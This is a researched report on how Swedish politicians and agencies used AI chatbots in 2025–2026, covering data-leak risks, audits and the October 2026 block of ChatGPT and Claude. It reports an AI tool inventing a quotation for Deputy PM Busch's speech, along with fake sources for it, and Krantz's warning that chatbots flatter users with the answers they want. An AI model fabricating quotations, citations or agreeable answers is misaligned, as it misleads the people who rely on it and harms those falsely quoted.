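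An agreement cannot remove Microsoft's exposure to the American CLOUD Act either. The cases differ mainly in how far Sweden trusts the United States and China. The EU has a Data Privacy Framework with the United States but no equivalent with China, and the United States is also Sweden's NATO ally. These are reasonable grounds for treating the companies differently, but they depend on political relations that can change during a contract.

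Swedish agencies had little firm guidance on which services to allow. In *A cloud policy for Sweden*, the government acknowledges a significant need for cloud services and uncertainty about how public bodies should use them. It refers to a proposal from the AI Commission, a government-appointed inquiry, to clarify how far public bodies may use cloud services from companies outside the EU, a category that includes both Microsoft and DeepSeek.

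An authority could even run DeepSeek on its own machines, out of the Chinese state's reach, because the company publishes models that anyone can download. It would still have to consider whether the model gave slanted answers or wrote insecure code. Foreign bans do not always distinguish clearly between using DeepSeek's own chatbot and running a downloaded model. In October 2026, the United States moved to ban DeepSeek from government agencies' IT systems because employees who used its models might transfer sensitive data to China, according to *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. That risk is plain when employees use the chatbot, but much smaller when an agency runs a downloaded model on its own server.

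## August 2025: the prime minister says he asks ChatGPT for a second opinion

In February 2025, the government told parliament that each agency should decide which AI services to restrict. Six months later, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens industri which AI services he used. The newspaper published the interview on 3 August, according to Danh's *AI in government?* (2025).

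Kristersson said he quite often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, if only for a second opinion. He gave examples of what he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He said his colleagues also used AI in their daily work, and that the government wanted to use it to process the huge amounts of data in the state administration.

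Other newspapers' accounts of the interview omit the details that matter most for the legal position: whether Kristersson had a free account, a paid personal one or one from his employer, and whether the Government Offices had an agreement with OpenAI or Mistral. "Colleagues" could mean ministers, political advisers or ordinary civil servants.

### The first reactions

By 5 August the foreign press was reporting the criticism. According to The Guardian's *‘We didn’t vote for ChatGPT’* (2025), Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, told the tabloid Aftonbladet that ChatGPT should not be used to work with sensitive information. Aftonbladet also ran an opinion piece that accused Kristersson of having "fallen for the oligarchs' AI psychosis". PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* identifies its author as Signe Krantz, a writer and lecturer.

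Tom Samuelsson, Kristersson's press secretary, replied that no security-sensitive information ended up in the chatbots. The prime minister used them more as a "sounding board", in the translation that appears in Min's *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*. (The Guardian has "ballpark", probably a slip for the Swedish *bollplank*.)

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that AI could not give a meaningful opinion on political ideas. In the tabloid Expressen, the consultant Jakob Ohlsson called Kristersson's approach amateurish, although he was an AI enthusiast and liked the prime minister's curiosity. Dagens industri took Kristersson's side in an editorial by Tobias Wikström.

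Swedish politicians had drawn criticism over chatbots before. In 2024 Olle Thorell, a Social Democratic member of parliament, used ChatGPT to write 180 parliamentary questions to ministers. Critics complained that he was overburdening the ministers' staff, who have to answer within a set time. Confidentiality was hardly an issue because such questions are public, whereas Kristersson's questions to ChatGPT were not meant for publication.

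### What harmless questions can reveal

Samuelsson's assurance covered only "security-sensitive" information, a term that normally refers to national security. Other information may still be secret, such as what another government has said in confidence. Samuelsson did not say whether Kristersson also followed eSam's stricter website test, and he spoke only for the prime minister, not for the colleagues who also used AI. There is no public evidence that Kristersson typed in anything secret, though outsiders cannot confirm that he didn't.

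A chatbot cannot usefully answer the prime minister's example question, whether the government should think the complete opposite, without some description of what the government thinks. Asking it reveals nothing if the policy is already public, but if the government is still deciding, he has to either describe a position that nobody outside his circle knows or ask in terms so general that the answer is of little use.

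Ohlsson argued that even innocuous questions carried a risk, because "a competent analyst can piece together the government’s strategic thinking from small clues". For example, a prime minister might ask on Monday how other countries have abolished tax relief on mortgage interest, on Wednesday which households lose most from such a reform, and on Friday how a party leader can defend breaking a promise to homeowners. A student could ask any of these questions, but all three coming from the prime minister's account within a week would suggest that the government is considering the reform and has already started to think about how to present it. A bank would pay well for that information, and a foreign government could learn in the same way how far Sweden might give in during a negotiation.

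eSam's advice to watch for such combinations is hard to follow, since each new question looks as harmless as the last and few people reread a month of old chats before typing the next one.

But the analyst would need the questions and would have to know who asked them. OpenAI would have the questions, and could tell they were Kristersson's if the account was in his name or if their content made his identity obvious. Others could get them by breaking into the account, working for the supplier or obtaining a legal order, though no report suggests that anyone did. Some of the questions would also be misleading, because a prime minister may ask about a policy in order to argue against it, and one who likes to test the opposite view will ask about many ideas he would never adopt. Still, intelligence services are used to working with unreliable fragments, and a head of government's questions are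 worth more effort to them than a case officer's.

Ohlsson also worried that Kristersson was entering his political thoughts into a model he did not understand, with an owner he did not control and servers in a country whose democratic future was uncertain. Krantz, too, thought a prime minister's use of chatbots could be a security risk. The objection about American servers applies less to Le Chat, whose supplier is a French company under EU law. But if Kristersson had used only Le Chat, critics would still have had reason to ask which account he used and what agreement covered it.

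According to Min, experts also feared that OpenAI would train later models on sensitive state information. For a prime minister, this is probably less dangerous than the theft of his chat history. Training is easy to avoid, and a thief who got into the history would learn far more than someone trying to extract a few old questions from a later model.

Politicians have sent their questions to American companies through search engines for decades, and Wikström treated search engines and chatbots alike in his defence of Kristersson. He wrote that the prime minister understands that one cannot trust what the internet's search capabilities turn up, whether AI produced it or not. The comparison is reasonable for trust but weaker for confidentiality, because people type a few words into a search engine, while they explain the background to a chatbot to get a good answer.

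Ohlsson's argument applies more to the kind of service Kristersson may have used than to AI use in general. In 2024, the European Commission had introduced its own tool, GPT@EC, on an experimental basis to help staff draft and summarise documents. In the same week as the Swedish debate, OpenAI announced that the entire US federal workforce could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for one dollar. A similar agreement for the Government Offices would have settled who may use the text and for what. It would have done little about Ohlsson's distrust of the United States, which is not an issue for the American government when it uses an American supplier.

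### Whether a chatbot's opinion is worth having

In the Guardian's summary, Dignum mainly argues that AI cannot give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and simply reflects the views of those who built it. The second claim is too strong if taken literally. A language model learns from text by a huge number of people who disagree with one another, and it can produce arguments for positions its developers dislike. But the developers choose what to train it on and which answers to reward, and those choices, which a prime minister has no practical way to inspect, affect which arguments come first and which sound reasonable.

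How much this matters depends on what he asks. If he asks "What have others done?", ChatGPT may get the facts wrong, but a civil servant can check the answer against the laws of the countries in question. When Kristersson asks whether the government should think the opposite, he may want a verdict, and then Dignum's objection applies fully. Or he may just want the best case against his own position, which can be useful even if its author doesn't believe it, since he can judge it on its merits. Fredrik Heintz, a professor of AI at Linköping University, defended this kind of use, saying it brings in other perspectives. Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight*, similarly describes Kristersson as using them to explore alternative viewpoints and consider different responses to political questions.

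The phrase "second opinion" implies an independent assessment, such as a patient expects from another competent doctor. But a chatbot works only from the prime minister's own description of the case, which will usually contain his assumptions and leave out what he has overlooked.

Krantz warned that chatbots tend to give people the answer they seem to want, even when they need a different one. This is a well-known weakness. Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT* takes up her point and warns that a leader who asks leading questions may only have his existing views reinforced. Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view is a partial remedy, since the chatbot will then supply objections. But it will do so just as readily when the original policy was right, so he still has to decide which side is better.

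Krantz also asked why he would turn to "random number generators" when he had a large and well-paid staff of experts. She wrote that correcting an AI's mistakes can take an expert longer than doing the job from scratch. That may well be true of a finished memorandum, but it is less convincing for a list of objections to a policy, where the reader can quickly discard the bad ones. Experts also have a weakness as critics, since they work for the person they are supposed to contradict. Their great advantage is that they know things about Sweden and its government that are not on the internet, and that they have to answer for their advice.

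Dignum also argued that the more Kristersson relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk that he would become overconfident in it. The worry is plausible, because people tend to check a machine less carefully after it has been right many times. But she offered no evidence that this had happened to Kristersson, and he could have avoided it by having someone verify the answers that mattered. Wikström thought Kristersson already knew not to trust the chatbot's answers.

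Politicians already consult newspapers, lobbyists and party colleagues, who may provide a useful idea without being reliable. That is one reply to PC Gamer, which wondered why anyone would bother with answers they cannot trust. Dignum's demand that "reliability can be guaranteed" would rule out most human advisers too. That demand makes more sense for a fact that a minister is about to repeat in public than for an idea he is considering.

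### Advice from something nobody elected

Dignum's remark "We didn't vote for ChatGPT" became the headline abroad. Swedish voters don't choose any of a prime minister's advisers, including his state secretaries, his civil servants and the lobbyists who write to him. They elect a parliament, which accepts or rejects a prime minister and can remove him if a policy fails, whoever suggested it. Asking for advice does not hand over the decision. Kristersson had spoken only of a second opinion, and nothing in the reporting suggests that he let a chatbot decide anything. Gizmodo raised the possibility that he had mentioned ChatGPT mainly to seem up to date.

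The objection is stronger if it is about influence that others cannot trace. A civil servant's advice often leaves a memorandum, or at least parliament can question the person who gave it. A lobbyist's letter becomes an official document when it arrives. If a prime minister gets an argument from a chat in a private account and uses it in a meeting, the others there cannot know where it came from or how he phrased the question.

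The problem is greater because many politicians consult the same few products. In Britain, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish member of the British parliament, used AI to write speeches. Unlike a biased adviser in one office, a popular model with a slant could push many governments in the same direction, and its supplier can change it without telling them. The Swedish critics did not show that this had happened, and it would probably have been difficult to show.

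Openness would partly address the concern. Leadbitter explained in a newspaper column that he chooses the subject and the evidence, then checks that the result matches what he wants to say. Kristersson had also voluntarily told the public that he used ChatGPT. Most of the reaction was hostile, which may have discouraged other ministers from disclosing their own use.

Warp News, a Swedish news site with an optimistic view of technology, considered the criticism of Kristersson misplaced but thought his deputy, Ebba Busch, deserved criticism for her use of AI.

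### The deputy prime minister's invented quotation

Busch, who was deputy prime minister and leader of the Christian Democrats, spoke on 27 June 2025 at Almedalen, an annual political festival on the island of Gotland. In her speech she quoted several Swedish feminists who had portrayed men as violent or dangerous. She called the journalist Elina Pahnke the angriest of them and attributed to her the line that men's power is concrete, not abstract, and "crushes lives".

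Pahnke could not remember writing this and found no trace of it when she searched. She asked the Christian Democrats where they had got it, and on 14 August she told the story in Aftonbladet. Busch apologised on Facebook the same evening and said that an AI tool had made up the quotation, as The Local reports in *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025).

Niklas's *Ebba Busch lies, singles out a journalist in a speech*, a post on a blog that is very hostile to Busch, includes a translation of the apology. Busch wrote that the quotation came from a search with an AI tool. When her team asked for the source, the tool cited a deleted tweet, with a date, status number and number of likes, and issue 48 of the newspaper Arbetet from 2017. Neither was easy to check, because the issue was not available digitally and only Pahnke's followers could see her account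 on X. Busch concluded that the tool had probably invented the sources too.

She did not say when her team had asked. If they asked before the speech, they accepted two sources they had been unable to look up. If they asked only after Pahnke complained, they had attributed a quotation to a named person without any source. In both cases they used the same tool to confirm its own answer, although a model that can invent a quotation can also invent a reference for it. They could have called Pahnke before the speech to check whether the quotation was real.

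Busch called the quotation a paraphrase of things said in other contexts and regretted attributing to Pahnke something she "did not say verbatim". Pahnke answered that Busch had not misquoted her but made the whole thing up. She said the problem was that a deputy prime minister had singled out individual journalists and lied about what they said, and she did not want people to treat it as an AI blunder. She had found a similar line by an Aftonbladet colleague, Tone Schunnesson, who had written five years earlier that misogyny is not an abstraction but kills women. The tool may have reworked Schunnesson's sentence and attributed it to Pahnke, but nobody has established that.

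Busch did not name the tool in her apology. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) identifies it as ChatGPT, but the OECD labels that text as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. The entry also lists Swedish coverage from the following days, in which an expert on Swedish Radio said Busch did not understand how AI works, and a senior figure at Aftonbladet demanded on 15 August that the Christian Democrats reveal their prompt. It is unclear whether they did. The prompt could have shown whether someone had asked for real quotations or for angry-sounding ones. The public access principle would not have given anyone the right to see what the party's staff had typed, because a political party is not a public authority.

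Niels Paarup-Petersen of the opposition Centre Party called it "totally absurd" that both the prime minister and his deputy now used AI to provide the facts for speeches and policy. He said that anyone who knows anything knows that language models hallucinate, and he thought the government's ignorance of this explained why it was struggling to deliver on AI and digitisation.

This was fair to Busch but less so to Kristersson, who had described asking for ideas and comparisons and had not, as far as anyone has shown, repeated an invented fact. Warp News had a point in separating the two cases. Busch's case lends some support to Dignum's warning about overconfidence, because it shows educated people at the top of Swedish politics accepting an answer because it was detailed. But it involved one search for one speech, so it is weak evidence of how months of daily use had affected anyone's judgement.

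The invented quotation in Busch's speech also had nothing to do with leaks. Her team wanted a quotation to use in public, and a chatbot with the best possible data processing agreement could have invented the same one. If the Government Offices had approved a tool for all their staff in 2025, that would have addressed much of what Ohlsson feared, but it would not have prevented what happened to Pahnke. The block of October 2026, which Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) links to security concerns over data processing, also addresses only the worry about leaks.

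### No known request for the prompts

Journalists had a precedent for asking to read a minister's chats, because the British magazine New Scientist had revealed Kyle's questions to ChatGPT earlier in 2025 after a freedom of information request. No request for Kristersson's prompts is publicly known, which is surprising given Sweden's principle of public access, though someone may have made one that was never reported.

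A request for the prompts might well have failed. The Government Offices could have argued that the prompts were working notes, or that it did not hold them because they were in a private account. But another dispute at the Prime Minister's Office showed that an authority's first view of what counts as a working note can be wrong.

That dispute concerned Henrik Landerholm, Kristersson's childhood friend and former national security adviser. According to a parliamentary question to the prime minister, *Statsministerns ansvar för utlämnande av handlingar enligt offentlighetsprincipen*, Dagens Nyheter had waited a very long time for documents about Landerholm. In December 2025, the Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the Government Offices for handling some requests more slowly than the Freedom of the Press Act requires.

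Parliament's Committee on the Constitution (KU), which examines how ministers carry out their duties, then reviewed how Kristersson's office released documents. The same office would have handled any request for his chats. In KU's *Oppositionspartiernas bedömning avseende granskningsresultat*, the opposition parties write that the office treated a damage assessment from March 2023 as internal working material until someone asked for it. The office then decided that the document was finished and therefore official, so it should have been in the register all along. Kristersson told the committee that his office had reached this conclusion too late and should have answered several requests faster.

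There also appears to be no record of a member of parliament reporting Kristersson to the committee over his use of chatbots. None of the reviews in the opposition's summary concerns AI. However, the summary includes only 25 case numbers, which run as high as 45, so a complaint about chatbots could be among those it omits.

Busch does appear in it, but for other reasons. Two of those reviews bear on her Almedalen speech. The committee repeated that ministers' statements must be correct and fair, and it judged a prepared speech more strictly than a remark in the heat of a debate. An invented quotation in a prepared speech would fall well short of that standard. But the committee declined to comment on what Busch had said about Israel, because she had said it as party leader. She gave the Almedalen speech on the Christian Democrats' own day at the festival, so the committee would probably have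 responded to a complaint about the quotation in the same way.

Neither affair seems to have changed any rules that autumn. Busch promised that her team would work differently, without saying how. Samuelsson defended Kristersson's practice and announced nothing new. The reported criticism of Kristersson barely addressed whether the Government Offices had approved the chatbots and signed an agreement, as IMY advised. As prime minister, he also headed the Government Offices, so he was in the best position to answer.

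## 2025 and 2026: agencies are told to use AI, and an audit finds misuse

By August 2025, when newspapers were arguing about Kristersson's chats, his government had asked 25 agencies what they were doing to use more AI. It put the question in their appropriation directions (*regleringsbrev*), the yearly letters that set each agency's budget and assignments. The agencies had to answer by 2 June 2025.

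### What the government asked

*Redovisning av myndighetens arbete med artificiell intelligens* (2025), the response from the digital agency Digg, restates the assignment. Each agency had to describe what it had done, or would do by 2027, to develop its use of AI. The description had to cover staff training, changes in working methods and cooperation with other agencies. Each agency had to analyse cost-effectiveness and ethical, legal and security risks only where it considered them relevant.

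The directions for 2026 included a new assignment, "Increase the ability to use AI and new technology through data-driven work". This time agencies had to show what their measures had achieved. They also had to explain how they dealt with risks and kept their use of AI ethical, secure and non-discriminatory, whether or not they thought the question relevant. Small agencies answered the assignment too, including the Agency for Accessible Media (MTM 2026), which lends out talking books and braille books and has a staff of about 110.

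Neither assignment ordered an agency to buy a chatbot or set a target for how many employees should use one. But the agencies were reporting to the ministries that prepare their budgets, and few managers would want to hand in an empty list. Expectations of AI were also high. In February 2025 the AI Commission had claimed that AI would transform society as thoroughly as the railway, electricity and the telephone, according to *AI – den bättre byråkraten?* by the media researcher Anne Kaun (2026). Kaun wonders whether the actual uses will be much more banal.

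Going by how the agencies restated their assignments, the government did not ask them how many employees were already using AI services without approval, a practice often called shadow AI. An agency could mention this under risks, but the government mostly learned about the AI that managers knew of.

### What Boverket, Digg and Försäkringskassan answered

Boverket, the housing and planning agency, started with a small experiment in 2024. It bought hardware, downloaded a language model and built a chatbot on its own servers to help staff answer questions about climate declarations, which developers must file for new buildings. The chatbot gave acceptable answers to a large majority of the test questions, but the local installation was fairly expensive, according to Boverket's *Användning av artificiell intelligens* (2025).

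In the spring of 2025, Boverket also tried eSam's AI lab, a closed platform where members could test several language models and build their own assistants. Boverket built one that answered questions about detailed development plans and another that edited its guidance texts into plainer language. It wanted to compare its own servers with cloud services and be ready to choose between them by the autumn.

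Boverket was considering a language model that all its employees could use in their daily work, including on unpublished material, which eSam's website test had kept out of public chatbots. It saw clear advantages in running a model on its own servers, because this would reduce the risk of sharing information with an AI service and so allow a wider range of uses.

The drawback was that if an agency bought enough computing power for its busiest hours, much of it would sit idle the rest of the time. Boverket thought it was rarely practical or affordable for a small agency to develop its own systems. It reported that other agencies, like Boverket itself, wanted a national cloud service for security as well as capacity.

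Until it had guidelines, Boverket confined AI to training sessions and tests with a small group of employees. It named the combination of cloud services and personal data as a significant risk. It also listed biased models, answers that nobody can explain, cyberattacks, energy use and the danger that AI companies' data collection would overload its website. It did not list employees' private chatbot accounts, although its restriction on AI use only works if employees follow it.

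Every Digg employee has had a ChatGPT account since 2025, according to the agency's *Redovisning av myndighetens användning av AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026). Digg also offered all staff a course called "Prompt like a pro", held a workshop on ChatGPT, and adopted an AI policy and a more detailed guideline. The accounts were presumably business accounts with a data processing agreement, since the national guidelines Digg had published with IMY told employers to require one.

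In 2025 Digg did not let its staff use AI tools on information under secrecy or on sensitive personal data. Staff used the tools to summarise government inquiries, ask questions about computer code and work on their own texts. This is close to the banal future that Kaun describes. Digg can do many of these useful tasks without using secret information because much of its work is analysis and guidance. An agency whose staff mainly handle citizens' cases would get less use out of the same tools under the same rule.

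Digg was also planning to join a pilot project with Försäkringskassan, the Social Insurance Agency, which runs Digg's computer systems. The project was for a locally run AI service for developers and IT specialists. An agency can use both a cloud service for open material and a local model for material that should stay in-house.

A year later, Digg, which promotes AI to the rest of the public sector, could not yet quantify what its own ChatGPT accounts had achieved. It described the results of its internal measures as mainly qualitative, such as faster processing of large amounts of information and more accurate analyses. It still wanted indicators of how quickly staff completed an analysis and how often they used AI for particular tasks. It also saw a need for more formal control of AI use.

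Försäkringskassan, which pays sickness and parental benefits, began automating decisions on benefits for parents of sick children in 2005. Its *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, dated 9 March 2026, describes AI that reads incoming documents and statistical profiles that pick out payments for closer checks. In one pilot, a profile aimed at a small group behind most deliberate overpayments led to more repayment claims and a higher share of police reports than ordinary checks. These uses are very different from an official asking a chatbot for a summary, so a long list of AI projects is little evidence of how employees use chatbots.

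In 2025 Försäkringskassan adopted a guideline on publicly available AI services. It had a separate procedure for checking the legality and risks of AI models before introducing them. It also offered its staff AI courses and surveyed employees and managers about their attitudes to AI. The agency stressed that the law largely determined whether and how it could use the technology.

### Two employees and Google Translate

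Five months later, on 27 August, Försäkringskassan's disciplinary board decided to refer two employees to prosecutors for translating documents with Google Translate without first removing sensitive personal data. Green (2026) writes in *Använde Google Translate på jobbet* that the text went to Google's servers and may therefore have leaked into the company's AI service.

The agency did not suspect them of deliberately breaking their duty of confidentiality. According to Green, leaking secret information can lead to up to four years in prison, but only a fine if the leak was careless. The board must make such a referral when an employee's conduct may be criminal, so the decision does not mean it considered them guilty. It waits for the legal outcome before deciding on a disciplinary penalty, which can range from a warning to dismissal. Thomas Åding, who chairs the union ST at the agency and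 sits on the board, expected this to take between six months and a year.

Both employees said they had been under heavy pressure to work faster and save money. Åding agreed that they had used the service wrongly, but wanted the board to see it as a mistake to be expected given the "enormous focus" on raising the pace. The explanation is believable, because a free website translates in seconds a document that might otherwise wait days for a translator, though people facing prosecution have good reason to blame their workload. They described pressure over production in general, and nothing in Green's account connects it to the government's AI assignments.

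It is unclear whether the 2025 guideline was in force when they made the translations, since Green does not date them. Even if it was, they may not have thought of Google Translate as an AI service. Many people have used it like a dictionary for well over a decade, and someone who would never paste a case file into ChatGPT might paste one into Google Translate without hesitation.

No one has reported that an outsider read the data or that Google used it for training. Even so, the case is the clearest publicly known Swedish example of what the early advice had warned about. By the time it became known, the agency had both a guideline and training.

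### The audit at Trafikverket

Trafikverket, the Transport Administration, is responsible for Sweden's state roads and railways. In early 2026 it checked which AI tools its employees were using and found "problematic" use in their work, according to *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Zakon i Biznes that draws on Euronews. The report also presents the audit as the reason for the Government Offices' block. Dolejš's *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*, a Czech report from October 2026, adds that employees had entered sensitive information into ten AI tools.

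Trafikverket does not appear to have published the audit, and the press accounts do not give the period it covered, the method, the number of cases, the kinds of information, the names of the ten tools or any recommendations. Anyone can ask Trafikverket for the report under the public access principle, although the agency could withhold parts that reveal weaknesses in its security.

The meaning of "ten tools" depends heavily on the auditors' method. If they studied network traffic, they could see which services the agency's computers had contacted and how often, but usually not what anyone had typed, because the connection is encrypted. If they interviewed or surveyed employees, they could learn what people had typed, but only as much as those people were willing to admit. To read the prompts, they would have needed logs from the AI services or monitoring software on the computers.

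The count of ten tools also doesn't measure frequency. Ten employees could each have made one mistake with a different tool, or hundreds could have pasted in documents every day. Staff do seem to have looked for help in many places, perhaps because one tool translated well, another transcribed meetings and a third wrote code. An employer that monitors only ChatGPT would miss most of these tools.

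"Sensitive" is just as vague. It could refer to an employee's sick leave, a contractor's bid in a procurement or a drawing of a tunnel. Trafikverket's *Information Security* tells suppliers that the agency is strengthening the protection of information about roads and railways against unauthorised access, improper influence and sudden data loss, with new rules from 1 January 2026. An engineer might ask a chatbot to shorten an inspection report that lists a railway bridge's weak points. The report may look like routine maintenance to the engineer, but a collection of such reports would help a saboteur choose a target. If the audit took place in early 2026, Trafikverket was asking more of its suppliers at about the same time as it found its own staff careless with AI tools.

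The accounts describe what Trafikverket employees entered into the tools. None reports that the information reached anyone beyond the companies that run the tools. Entering information covered by secrecy into a consumer chatbot would already be an unlawful disclosure. But showing that a foreign state or a competitor had obtained the bridge report would require further evidence, such as a break-in at the supplier or the text turning up elsewhere.

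Trafikverket can't search an AI company's servers for such evidence, so the lack of a known leak is only weakly reassuring, though it is no reason to assume that one occurred.

### How common is shadow AI?

There seems to be no reliable Swedish figure for how many public employees use unapproved AI services. Akavia's 2024 survey asked employers rather than their staff.

Most of the figures in circulation come from the private sector. HiQ's *Generative AI is becoming the new insider risk at work* cites a Deloitte survey in which 77 per cent of employees who used AI at work used models that their employer had neither developed nor bought. Of all the AI users, 52 per cent used free public services, 25 per cent paid for tools themselves, and 19 per cent used only their employer's AI.

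HiQ is a consulting firm and stands to gain if the problem looks large. Its percentages also apply only to people who use AI at work, not to all employees. If four in ten employees at an agency used AI, 77 per cent of those users would be about three in ten of all staff. Public employees work under secrecy rules that don't apply to most private employees, which may make them more careful, or just less willing to answer truthfully.

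More importantly, the survey figures don't show what people typed. An employee who asks ChatGPT for a synonym counts the same as one who pastes in a medical certificate. HiQ also cites a 2024 Cisco study in which 48 per cent of companies reported that confidential data had been entered into public AI services. That study does address what people entered, but it counts companies, so one careless employee among thousands would be enough to put a company in the 48 per cent.

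An agency could get a better estimate by combining two methods. It could count visits to known AI services on its own network, which would miss use on private phones, and ask staff in an anonymous questionnaire what they had entered, which would miss those who prefer not to tell. Both figures would be inexact, but together they would show whether the problem involved a handful of people or a whole department. The Trafikverket audit may contain similar estimates, which is one reason its publication would be useful to other agencies.

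### Blocks at the Tax Agency and SiS, and a review at the Enforcement Authority

At least two agencies, the Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care (SiS), had stopped relying on their employees' judgement and blocked AI services by 23 October 2026, when Dagens PS reported on the Government Offices' plans. Dolejš writes that both had blocked ChatGPT and Claude. The Enforcement Authority, which collects unpaid debts, had not decided whether to do the same, and InternetUA reports that it was considering similar restrictions.

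The foreign accounts largely repeat Swedish Radio's reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They give no dates or reasons for the two blocks, so it is impossible to tell whether the Tax Agency and SiS acted before or after the Trafikverket audit, or whether they knew of it. They also do not specify whether the blocks apply to work phones as well as computers, whether other chatbots are still accessible, or which approved tools staff can use instead.

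One likely reason for the blocks is the sensitivity of the agencies' records. Absolute secrecy covers most of what the Tax Agency knows about people's taxes, so its staff can disclose very little of it. SiS keeps records of drug use, violence and mental illness among children and adults in compulsory care. The Enforcement Authority knows who cannot pay their debts. Pasting a single document from any of these agencies into a chatbot could do a person lasting harm. But other agencies, such as Försäkringskassan, hold equally private information, and a block may just as well reflect one security manager's caution.

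The Tax Agency (Skatteverket) did not object to AI as such. The government had commissioned a study of a shared "AI workshop" for the public sector, and the Tax Agency's answer covered what agencies needed, their uncertainty about cloud services from countries outside the EU, and the risks of using those services. An agency can want shared public AI and still keep its staff off ChatGPT's public website, and that restriction is easier to defend if the shared service is delivered.

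### Blocking, training or a better tool

A block will stop employees from pasting case files into a chatbot on the computers it covers, whether they are careless, uninformed or in a hurry. It also lets the employer show clearly what it did to prevent disclosures, if someone later asks.

How much a block helps depends on which services it covers. Trafikverket's staff had used ten tools, so blocking ChatGPT and Claude would have left at least eight of them open. It would not have stopped the two employees at Försäkringskassan either. An employer can instead block every AI service it has not approved, but then it has to keep finding new ones, and ordinary websites keep adding AI functions. The strictest solution is to allow access only to approved websites, which would make it hard for an investigator or a press officer to do their job.

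Blocking a web address can also prevent approved use. If Digg blocked ChatGPT's website, its employees would likely lose access to the accounts it had given them, unless its network could distinguish those accounts from private ones.

No Swedish agency seems to have published a comparison of employees' behaviour before and after a block. Visits to ChatGPT from work computers would fall, but this would not show how many employees had switched to their phones. HiQ, citing the Cisco study, reports that 27 per cent of companies had banned public AI services entirely, so bans were common, but the figure does not show whether they worked.

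Training interferes less with people's work than blocking does, and it can also cover services that aren't blocked. An employee who understands that text sent to an outside company has left the agency can apply this to ChatGPT, Google Translate and new services. In 2025, Digg argued for joint training across the public sector, partly because the EU's AI Act requires organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it.

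The evidence on training mostly measures attendance. The pages with the national guidelines had nearly 64,000 unique visitors in 2025, and about 250 people took Digg's course on the AI Act for public-sector lawyers. Digg says they were very satisfied. None of this shows whether anyone became less likely to paste a case file into a chatbot. Försäkringskassan's experience gives some reason to doubt it, though two employees in a very large agency are too few to show that its courses failed. If the two were right about the pressure, they may have needed more time or a safe way to get a translation more than another course.

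That is a reason to give employees an approved tool for work they are tempted to do elsewhere. Boverket's wish for a language model that could handle unpublished material and its interest in local servers fit this reasoning.

But the tool has to be approved for the material that staff are tempted to put into a chatbot. Digg's staff had AI tools in 2025 but were not allowed to enter secret information or sensitive personal data. At an agency like Försäkringskassan, such a rule would exclude most of the letters and certificates that case officers want help with. A tool approved for these documents needs a firmer legal basis and stronger protection, and is likely to cost more. If it is also noticeably worse than the chatbot employees have at home, some of them will keep using that one.

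The evidence for this remedy is no stronger than for the others. Digg has not reported whether its staff stopped using private accounts once they had official ones. The Deloitte figures fit the idea that people turn to outside tools when their employer offers nothing suitable, but they would look much the same if employees preferred tools they already knew. An agency could test this fairly easily by surveying its staff anonymously about private accounts before it introduces a tool and again six months later.

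The case at Försäkringskassan adds the threat of punishment. This might make other employees more careful, since few of them probably realized they could be prosecuted for using a translation website. It might also discourage them from reporting mistakes, which eSam and Nacka had both asked staff to do. An employee who has just pasted the wrong document into a chatbot can still delete the chat or ask the security department for help. But if she expects to be referred to prosecutors, she has a strong reason to tell nobody, and the agency loses its best chance of finding out what its staff are doing.

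## October 2026: the Government Offices block ChatGPT and Claude

On Monday 26 October 2026, the Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude for their staff, eight weeks after Försäkringskassan's disciplinary board referred two employees to prosecutors for using Google Translate. Ekot, a news programme on the public broadcaster Sveriges Radio, had reported the plan on Friday 23 October. Its source was "internal information", according to an item from the news agency TT that Dagens PS published the same afternoon.

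Mikael Wettercrantz, the digitalisation director, explained the block on the Government Offices' intranet, saying that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security". In the published quotes, he did not report a leak or accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of mishandling anything. InternetUA reported that he warned of "negative consequences", but the word "negative" does not appear in TT's Swedish version.

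Some employees had been using AI services although the Government Offices had no agreement with the suppliers on the security of the information employees shared, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). This adds to what Kristersson said in 2025, when he mentioned that his colleagues used AI but not what kind of accounts they had. It is still unclear how many employees used services without such an agreement and what they typed into them.

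### Who decided, and for whom

The Government Offices made the decision as a public authority, as Jørgenrud (2026) told Norwegian readers in *Sverige strammer inn på KI*. They can only decide about their own computers. Many foreign headlines attributed the block to "the Swedish government", although Swedish has separate words for the government (*regeringen*) and the Government Offices (*Regeringskansliet*).

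About 5,100 people work at the Government Offices, according to Intric (2026), a Stockholm software company that supplies them. The Swedish state employs well over 200,000 people, so the block covered at most two or three per cent of them. 24 Kanal's *Швеция запретила ChatGPT и Claude в государственных учреждениях* (2026), a Ukrainian report, makes the block sound wider because its headline refers to a ban in "state institutions". The Tax Agency and SiS also had blocks, which they had imposed themselves.

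It is not publicly known who signed the decision. Wettercrantz explained it to the staff, but he may have been carrying out a superior's wishes. The prime minister formally heads the Government Offices. Sweden had held a general election on 13 September, and a photo caption in Il Post describes Kristersson as prime minister on 16 October, ten days before the block. It is unclear from the caption whether he then led a new government or a caretaker one, which stays in office until a successor is ready. Kristersson had told Dagens industri about his use of ChatGPT, but nothing suggests that he took part in the decision to block it.

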